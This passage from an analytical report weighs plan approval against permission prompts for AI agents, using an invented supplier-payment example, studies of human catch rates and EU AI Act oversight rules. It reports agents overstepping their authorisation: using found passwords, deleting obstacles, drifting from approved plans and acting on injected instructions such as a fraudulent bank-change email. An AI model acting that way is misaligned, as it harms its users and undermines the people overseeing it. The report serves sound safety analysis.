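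After each call, Soteria compares the result with what the tool should have produced. If they don't match, it aborts the run, because its description of the tool was wrong and the verification of the plan may be wrong too. These checks enforce the rules but can still let an agent depart from the plan to reach the goal. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the transitions in the plan.

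### An agent asked to clear overdue invoices

The following example uses an invented furniture maker. A finance officer asks an agent to clear the company's overdue supplier invoices. With read-only access, the agent finds four of them:

- Harlow Timber, 9,600
- Dene Packaging, 4,400
- Brightwell Paints, 3,250
- Northside Couriers, 1,150

A vague plan might read:

1. Find the overdue invoices.
2. Check the details.
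3. Pay the suppliers.
4. Update the records.

The officer can hardly object to any of this, but also learns almost nothing from it. The plan does not identify the suppliers, the sums or the accounts, or define what it means to check the details. A reviewable plan would give the officer something to test:

| Part of the plan | Proposed terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pay the four listed invoices and no others |
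| Accounts | Pay from the supplier account ending 4417, to the bank details held in the supplier register at 9 a.m.; Harlow Timber's account ends 3056 |
| Tools | Read invoices, orders, delivery records and supplier emails; make bank payments; mark invoices as paid. No sending emails or editing the supplier register |
| Order of work | Match each invoice to an order and a delivery record, pay it, then mark it as paid |
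| Maximum sums | The amount of each invoice, paid once; 18,400 in total |
| Irreversible steps | The four bank payments |
| Stopping conditions | Hold an invoice and ask the officer if the bank details, amount or delivery record do not match, or if a payment fails |

The officer remembers that half the paint arrived damaged and that a colleague is disputing the bill. The delivery record shows only that the paint arrived. The officer deletes the Brightwell invoice, which lowers the maximum total to 15,150, and accepts the rest. A fixed payment ceiling would not have caught this problem, because the bill was genuine and the sum was correct.

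The agent pays Northside Couriers. While it checks the next invoice, an email arrives, apparently from Harlow Timber, saying that the company has changed banks and asking for payment to an account ending 8820. The email might be genuine or fraudulent. What happens next depends on how detailed the plan is and how firmly it binds the agent.

| Type of plan | If the officer approved the vague plan | If the officer approved the reviewable plan |
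|---|---|---|
| Informative | The agent can pay the new account, and the officer may never notice | The agent can pay the new account, but an auditor can later see that it departed from the plan |
| Instructed | Paying the new account is consistent with the plan, since the agent may treat the email as the latest details | The agent should stop and ask, but nothing prevents the payment if it does not |
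| Enforced | The software has no approved account to compare with, so it allows the payment | The software blocks the payment because account 8820 is not on the approved list |

Only enforcing the reviewable plan guarantees that the payment is blocked, whatever the model requests. Enforcing the vague plan achieves almost nothing, because nearly any payment to a supplier fits it. The reviewable plan may well work without enforcement, but that depends on the model recognising that the stopping condition applies. If the email adds that "your finance team has already confirmed the change", the model might treat the change as confirmed.

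Other controls could miss the same problem. A limit on the total would let the payment through because the amount has not changed. A permission prompt that read "Pay Harlow Timber 9,600?" would show the officer a familiar name and the expected amount. The prompt would help only if it also showed that the account had changed.

Once the software blocks the payment, the officer should see the old and new account numbers and the email that requested the change. The officer calls Harlow on a number the company already had, not one from the email. If the change is genuine, the officer approves the new account for this invoice. If it is not, Harlow's invoice stays unpaid until the agent can pay the original account. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with the payment to Dene Packaging, which has not changed.

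The check has to use a copy of the bank details made at approval. If it used the live supplier register and the agent could edit that register, the agent could enter account 8820 first and then make a payment that passed the check. However, a fixed copy also blocks a correct payment when a colleague has legitimately updated the register since 9 a.m.

Enforcement also cannot correct an error that was already in the plan. If a fraudster had changed the register the week before, the officer would have approved the fraudulent account and the software would have enforced the plan. The person or software reviewing the plan therefore has to check important facts against a source other than the agent's research.

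### Plans that go out of date or grow too long

An agent often learns during a run that the next step in its plan is wrong. Sending each change back for approval takes time. In the earlier calculation, reviewing the plan took four minutes per task, and reviewing individual prompts took eight. If each change takes two minutes to review, two changes per task eliminate the saving.

A plan can avoid some of these interruptions by including steps for handling problems. For example, the officer could approve an instruction to hold any invoice without a delivery record and continue with the others. This works for common problems that someone can describe beforehand, but the agent still refers unusual ones to the officer.

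A plan can also be too detailed to review easily. An officer can read a 200-word plan in under a minute, but a plan that lists 400 invoices would be as tiring as a queue of prompts. According to Ronacher, Claude Code's instructions asked the model for a plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively", two demands that conflict on large tasks.

Software and the officer could divide the reading. Software can compare all 400 accounts with the register and all 400 sums with the orders. The officer would see the total, the largest payments and any supplier whose details had changed recently. Magentic-UI also lets users save plans and run them again. For a monthly task, the screen could highlight what differs from the last approved plan, though people may pay less attention to a plan that looks familiar.

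Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong details. Kellogg (2026) writes in *Plan Mode Is A Trap* that people in the planning conversations he has watched often got stuck on the choice of technology and neglected what the agent could not know, such as who would use the software and which parts tended to break. His evidence is informal and comes from 10 to 15 conversations, but the same problem could easily occur in finance, where an officer could debate the order of the payments and forget the damaged paint. A checklist like Microsoft's may help if it directs attention to facts outside the agent's records.

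### The gap between a plan and its execution

A harmless plan can still lead to harmful actions. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has permission to "remove duplicate invoices". It finds two bills from the same courier for the same amount and deletes one, but the bills were for separate deliveries. The officer approved the goal, and the agent made its mistake when applying it to a particular case.

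Anthropic's account of auto mode describes several ways in which agents exceed what a user has authorised. An agent may use a password it happens to find, delete something that seems to be in the way, mistake a shared system for a test system, or follow hostile instructions in a web page or file. All of these can happen after a person has approved a sensible plan. Zhu and Cai therefore argue that the central question is now whether the whole system can carry out a task within the user's intent and the applicable rules, rather than whether a model can produce a plausible plan.

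Supporters can reply that plan approval was never meant to be the only control. The furniture maker could let the agent mark possible duplicates but not delete them, and use an automated check for unfamiliar actions. OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected tool whose description labels it as destructive. That protection depends on the label, which a tool's maker might omit. The reply is sound, but it means that plan approval cannot replace the existing limits and checks on individual actions.

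A related objection is that an agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that drive its behaviour, just as a chatbot's explanation may leave out what determined its answer. This matters less for much of a plan, because the officer can judge the proposed actions without knowing the reasons behind them. If the model proposes a payment of 9,600 to account 3056, the amount and account are correct or incorrect whatever its reason. If software enforces those terms, a misleading explanation does not allow the agent to pay more or to pay a different account.

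The objection is more serious when it concerns what the agent left out. Suppose the company had six overdue invoices and the agent included only four. Each proposed payment could be correct even though the selection favoured one supplier over another for no good reason. To detect this, the officer needs the accounting system's full list of overdue invoices and the rule used to choose among them. With open-ended work, such as ranking strategies or selecting evidence for a report, there may be no such list. Plan approval then protects much less against a hidden or mistaken reason.

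### Approval in stages

Some tasks can't be usefully planned at the start. If the officer asks why the company keeps paying suppliers late, the agent cannot propose a remedy until it has found the cause. A detailed plan written before then would be guesswork, and holding the agent to it could prevent it from following the evidence.

The officer can instead approve the investigation and the remedy separately. They might first give the agent two hours of read-only access to invoices and approval records. If the agent finds that invoices above 5,000 wait for a manager who works only on Mondays, it could propose a second approver and list the settings it would change. The officer would then have a concrete proposal to review.

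Coding products already use several checkpoints. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user to review a plan and later to review the resulting pull request. The later review can catch code that does not do what the plan described. For invoices, the company needs a checkpoint between preparing the payments and making them, because a review of the finished work would come after the money had been sent.

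A good place for a checkpoint is just after the agent learns something that determines the next step, or just before it does something irreversible. Too many checkpoints would turn plan approval back into a series of permission prompts. Small tasks may not need a plan, and Microsoft and Cursor both advise users to skip planning for simple edits. Outside coding, however, the size of a task is a poor guide to how much review it needs. A bank transfer takes one step but may deserve more scrutiny than a long search through old invoices.

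### When the agent should ask again

Between planned checkpoints, the company needs triggers for renewed approval. IMDA's examples of unusual behaviour that might require approval include access to a system outside the agent's work and a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the invoice agent, suitable triggers might be:

- a new recipient or changed bank details
- a sum above the approved maximum
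- a tool or set of records that the plan did not include
- an irreversible action that the officer had not approved
- the end of a fixed period, such as the working day

Software can test all of these triggers without a model having to judge whether the change matters. Other triggers need judgement, such as "Ask again if the supplier seems to be in financial trouble". This could be useful, but two models might apply it differently, and the one running the task might miss the signs. The company can use both kinds, as long as it does not rely on a model's judgement to protect a payment it cannot recover.

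The renewed request should show what has changed, why the agent proposes the change, and what it has already done. The officer who considers Harlow's new account needs to know that the courier's payment has gone through, since refusing the change will not reverse that payment. If the agent has to wait overnight, it should also recheck the outstanding invoices before it resumes, in case a colleague has paid one by hand.

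A pause can itself cause errors by leaving records incomplete. Suppose the agent has paid Dene Packaging but not yet marked the invoice as paid when another trigger stops the run. A colleague who sees the invoice still listed as overdue might pay it again. The plan should therefore let the agent record a completed payment before it stops, while the software continues to block new payments.

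## What studies show about people approving actions and plans

Permission prompts and plan approval both rely on people noticing what is wrong with what they are asked to approve. Researchers have tested this much more directly for single actions than for plans. Even for single actions, the catch rate ranges from about one in seven to three in four, depending on what reviewers saw and how often bad requests came up.

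### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest test compared people with the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews any action that fixed rules have not already allowed. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

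The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check allowed.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
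| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On these figures, if a company ran the check first and then asked a person about every command it allowed, the person would stop six more. That would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Adding the check to a process that relied on people would raise the catch rate by 76 percentage points.

The person adds so little partly because testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent (six of 116) of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116.

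The study has several limits besides Anthropic's commercial interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than a developer would. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching them. Anthropic did not test trained reviewers or better prompts. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, and someone who rejected 13.6 percent of all prompts at random would have caught dangerous commands at the same rate. In ordinary use people reject about 3 percent of prompts, so the testers probably did react to the danger, but only weakly.

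The study also used commands that were obviously dangerous, whereas the check's known weakness is in judging what the user has agreed to. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed nine of them (17 percent), though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant by such requests, so people might add more than 0.6 points in these cases.

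Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The tester study is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review that carefully.

### How much of the problem is fatigue

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 percent of the time. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped it about 5 percent of the time, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far, although Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of the drop reflects their haste rather than fatigue.

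Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed five in six dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts without changing anything else might therefore bring the detection rate back up to only 17 percent.

Many users stop reading permission prompts for reasons other than tiredness, such as habit or wanting to dismiss the prompt. In a pre-study survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, attributes repeated approval partly to habit and pressure to deliver, and warns against interpreting it as growing trust.

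Some approval prompts give users too little information to judge an action, even if they read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and counts weaknesses in user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough (a few reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

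### What happens when reviewers see more

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more informative prompts raised the catch rate among 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

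Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
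| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both displays led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

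The better displays also made people refuse more safe requests, which matters a great deal when unsafe ones are rare. Suppose a bank's reviewers see 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and behave as the volunteers did. With the short description, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 safe ones. With the best display, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 safe ones. They would stop three more unsafe requests, but they would also refuse nearly 60 more safe ones and spend twice as long reading. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for file searches.

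The best display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test without reviewers, Hossain and colleagues found that this software detected 89 percent of 120 violations. Any violations it misses would not appear in the summary the reviewer reads. When the researchers let the software block actions by itself, unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent.

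Automated review did less well in a second experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, and some relied on a model's review. Others wrote standing rules in advance, setting each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

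The group with standing rules did worst. Yan's counts imply that it stopped about 40 percent of the excessive actions, and the reported differences between groups imply about 54 percent for automated review and about 60 percent for approval of every action. The gap between the latter two is well within the margin of error, so the experiment shows no sign of the large advantage for automated review that Anthropic found.

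The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. These participants saw about 11 prompts in the day, compared with 18 for those who were asked to approve every action, yet they approved excessive actions at a higher rate.

However, an excessive action is not always harmful, and a user may welcome something they did not ask for. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may therefore have been sensible. The testers in Anthropic's study had no comparable reason to approve a dangerous command.

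### Why the catch rates differ so much

The experiments differ in how often reviewers met a bad request:

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate of people who reviewed each action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

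Reviewers have much more reason to read the next request when half of them are bad than when they have already approved 200 harmless ones. Bad requests are rare in most workplaces, so Anthropic's design is closer to ordinary work in this respect. But the experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from rarity alone. A loan officer with training, a clear display and responsibility for real money might do much better than 13.6 percent, even when bad requests are rare.

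People do sometimes stop serious threats outside such experiments. In a 2026 test incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected malicious code. One success is not enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such code, because it leaves out how many similar attempts other reviewers approved.

### What approval rates in everyday use can show

Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use of Claude Code. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier account, but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Supporters of plan approval could cite this as evidence that people read plans and ignore prompts.

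The figures fit that interpretation, but they are override rates, which measure the share of all requests that reviewers reject, not the share of bad requests they catch. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous, and reject 30. Their approval rate is 97 percent whether those 30 include all five dangerous prompts or none.

The rejection rate for plans also doesn't show whether users caught the dangerous ones. If 20 plans in 1,000 are dangerous and users reject 390, they may have stopped all 20, or they may have rejected 390 harmless plans because they preferred a different software library. Rejecting a plan can be a way to ask for changes, and people who ask for a plan may already expect to revise it. Plans also give people more to react to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that the approvals with the most information concern plans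 and file edits, while most prompts in products show a single line of raw command text.

The 97 percent figure also excludes prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The commands that users still see may therefore not be typical.

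Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people may have used it more often for work where mistakes are serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, with 100 flagged in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, the published rates would give about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, reversing the order of the percentages. Anthropic does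 not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so readers cannot tell from these figures which mode leads to less harm overall.

### Developers who trust the plan

Interviews and observation can show what people do with a plan once they have approved it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

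- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task
- planning the task with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

They rarely did the third. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and glanced at the log if they looked at all. They talked most about the fourth, and several checked the plan instead of the work, assuming that if the plan looked right, the agent had followed it and the code was sound. One developer, who read the plan and corrected anything they disliked, said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between."

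This habit gives plan approval an effect its supporters did not intend, because a person who has approved a plan may feel that the review is finished and look less closely at what follows. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read. Another shortcut was deferring to the agent, which the developers did most in areas they did not know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

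Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same technology company as the researchers, where they had generous budgets and early access to tools. The interviews also did not measure how many errors the habit let through.

The assumption that agents follow their plans is doubtful, though. Park and colleagues watched 19 developers supervise coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they worked. The researchers also analysed 12,912 comments from 102 Reddit threads dated May to August 2026. In those threads, developers complained that agents changed the criteria in a plan, made their own assumptions or added work nobody had requested. Long sessions made this worse, because agents started building on their earlier assumptions.

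The developers responded by putting even more effort into their plans. They listed the files an agent could change and the things it must not touch, split work into smaller pieces, and wrote down in advance what would count as finished. Some repeated the plan at every step so the agent would not lose track of it. Several believed this saved work later, and one reported leaving agents to run for days without interruption.

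But planning had not replaced checking. The researchers selected the 30 threads with the most discussion of supervision and tagged 366 excerpts about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about watching the agent. These counts reflect how often people discussed each activity, not how much time they spent on it. Park and colleagues did not measure whether better plans led to fewer errors, but they suggest studying this in later research.

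### Experiments on plan review

The most relevant experiment on plans is smaller in scope than Anthropic's study and uses an older model. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent based on GPT-3.5 to complete six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result, and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct outcome.

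Three of the six plans had flaws. The table shows how people who could not edit those plans judged them. The ranges cover two groups, one of which could correct the agent later.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in a single step, so the agent made only one | 11–20% | 0% |
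| Credit card payment | At least one step that did not match the action needed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | At least one step that did not match the action needed | 3–10% | 44% |

The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so it was reasonable to trust it. The currency plan is the fairest test because it failed every time. At least four in five people still trusted it. When people could edit the plan, their plans improved slightly, and between 10 and 13 percent of them got a correct result. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

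Three plans were correct at the start, and editing made each of them worse on average, although supporters count the freedom to edit as an advantage of plan approval. For a task about setting alarms, the starting plan scored five out of five, but the edited plans averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The share of correct results fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent.

Correcting the agent during the work had more consistent benefits. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting people intervene at that stage raised the share of correct results from 3–6 percent to 22–23 percent. Across all the tasks, the agent still produced a wrong result in about a third of the runs that began with a top-rated plan (235 of 717).

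These numbers may not carry over to current agents. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that newer models would avoid, and the software allowed only one action per main step. Some participants may have spoiled good plans by breaking that rule. The participants also had no professional knowledge of the tasks, unlike a finance officer who knows the suppliers. The finding that people trust a tidy, plausible plan whether or not it is correct may hold for longer. He and colleagues found that letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate on any of the six tasks, and made it less accurate on one.

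Other research on working with agents is more encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone. Completing more tasks is a benefit, but it does not show that a person would notice a dangerous step.

### The experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies planted dangerous plans and counted how many the reviewers stopped, though such a test may exist elsewhere. The flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment would have wasted time or left a task half done. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, but in permission prompts rather than plans. These results, including the 39 percent rejection rate, therefore do not show how often reviewers would stop a dangerous plan.

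A direct test would use people who do the work for a living, such as finance officers reviewing payments in a realistic copy of their own system. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups: approving individual actions, approving plans, approving plans while an automated check also ran, or approving nothing while the check ran alone. All four groups would handle the same tasks with the same planted problems. The group approving only actions and the group approving plans without the check would get the same total reading time. Otherwise, plan approval might appear better just because people spent longer on it.

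The planted problems should differ in where a person could notice them. For the furniture maker's invoice agent, they might include:

| Planted problem | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier | Checking a detail against a reliable source |
| A genuine invoice for goods that arrived damaged | Using knowledge the agent lacks |
| Two overdue invoices missing from the plan | Noticing an omission |
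| Several harmless steps that together reveal confidential prices | Seeing how steps combine |
| A sound plan from which the agent departs after approval | Whether any other control stops the action |

Plan reviewers cannot catch the last problem by reading the plan, so researchers should count the harmful actions that take effect in the test system as well as the plans that people reject. They should also count the good plans that people reject or make worse, since a reviewer can stop every dangerous plan by rejecting all plans.

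Planted problems would have to be rare, perhaps one plan in 50, and the test would have to last for weeks so that participants had time to become bored and form habits, which would make it expensive. Suppose reviewers of individual actions stop 14 percent of planted problems and plan reviewers stop 30 percent. If each person met one problem, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If plan reviewers stopped only 20 percent, researchers would need about 600 in each group. Giving each person several problems would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion, because the same person tends to make similar decisions.

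A company that already runs an automated check would learn the most from comparing the last two groups. In Anthropic's study, people who approved individual commands would have added 0.6 percentage points to what the check caught. Plan reviewers might add far more because, unlike a check that sees only one action at a time, they could know about the damaged paint or notice a missing invoice.

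## What laws and official guidance require of human oversight

Lawmakers and regulators have written rules on human oversight without evidence from such an experiment. Most of the binding rules cover automated decisions in general, and the most detailed guidance on agents is voluntary.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state. Article 14, its main rule on human oversight, covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions neither agents nor plans.

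Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider. The requirement suggests that plan approval alone would not be enough. If an officer approved a loan agent's plan but could not reach the agent until it finished, the officer could not oversee most of the run.

Under paragraph 2 of Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they come from the intended use or from foreseeable misuse. Financial loss is not listed. If the agent pays out the same loan twice, the bank loses money, but Article 14 focuses more on errors such as refusing applicants because of their ethnicity.

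Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For plan approval, the provider might build a screen that pauses the agent until an officer accepts the plan, or tell the bank to have an officer review each plan. The paragraph requires neither and does not specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs.

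Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each point to the loan agent.

| Point | What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | The officer knows that the agent can confuse customers with the same name, and can see which files it opened |
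| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The bank warns the officer about approving out of habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which documents an income figure came from |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can process an application by hand or cancel a refusal |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The officer can stop a run without leaving the customer's record half changed |

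Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. An officer could know about the bias and still miss most errors, since Green found that it persists after training. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, maximum number of decisions per hour or minimum time for each review.

Point (d) is harder to apply to agents than to predictions. An officer can disregard a default estimate at any time before the bank decides on the loan. When the agent's output is a payment, the bank may be unable to reverse it, so the officer can override it reliably only if the software holds the payment. This is a strong reason to hold such payments, but point (d) does not expressly require it.

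A person "on the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms, could satisfy all five points, because none of them requires the system to wait for a human decision. Paragraph 5 does require a wait, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

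EU lawmakers require human approval before a system's output can take effect, but only for one kind of prediction, which is comparatively easy to review. Two people can look at the same pair of images and answer one question, but to review a loan agent's plan, they would have to judge many steps and notice any that were missing.

### What Article 26 adds for deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation may otherwise decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

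The word "support" in Article 26 could matter a great deal. A bank that gives an officer 240 requests a day and two minutes for each has arguably not supported that officer, even if the officer is well trained and can refuse any payment. But the article does not define support, so a regulator would have to argue each case separately.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk the act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks count as meeting the general monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law. How closely a bank watches its loan agent may therefore depend more on those rules than on the AI Act.

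The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under its control. These logs would help an auditor find a payment that departed from an approved plan only if the bank had also kept the plan, and Article 26 does not mention plans.

Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A loan applicant would therefore learn from the notice that the bank uses an agent, but not whether anyone read the file.

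### Why many agents fall outside the high-risk class

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list is exhaustive, and it does not include ordinary office work such as paying suppliers or writing software.

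The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these categories. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Applied to some typical agents, the draft suggests the following results:

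| Agent | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses individuals who apply for loans | High-risk | Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness |
| Assesses only companies that apply for loans | Not high-risk | That entry covers individuals, not companies |
| Pays a furniture maker's suppliers | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list this use |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment |
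| Offered for any office task, with no clear limits | High-risk | Its intended purpose includes high-risk uses |

The last row matters most for agents, because many providers sell them for general use. According to the European Commission, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. Whether many agents count as high-risk therefore depends partly on how their providers describe them. A provider could keep a general office agent out of the high-risk class by clearly and consistently ruling out uses such as hiring and personal credit.

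A bank that used this agent to assess loan applicants anyway could take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's intended purpose. It would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for a system it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system has only a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, and so may qualify for an exemption. But requiring human involvement is not enough on its own, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

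Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts. Suppose one agent collects payslips, another calculates a risk score and a third drafts the refusal. The draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if one of them might qualify for an exemption on its own.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

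### When the EU duties start

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, but the obligations have not changed. A bank using a loan agent therefore has 16 more months to comply.

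According to the European Commission's summary of the transitional provisions, the act covers systems that were already on the market when the rules take effect only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, so how soon many agents come under Article 14 could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

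Other parts of the AI Act still apply to agents outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category but fall within the existing definitions. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to them. Transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content have also applied since 2 August 2026. If an agent's underlying model is among the most capable, the model's provider may also have to manage the risks of autonomous behaviour. None of these rules requires a person to review the agent's actions.

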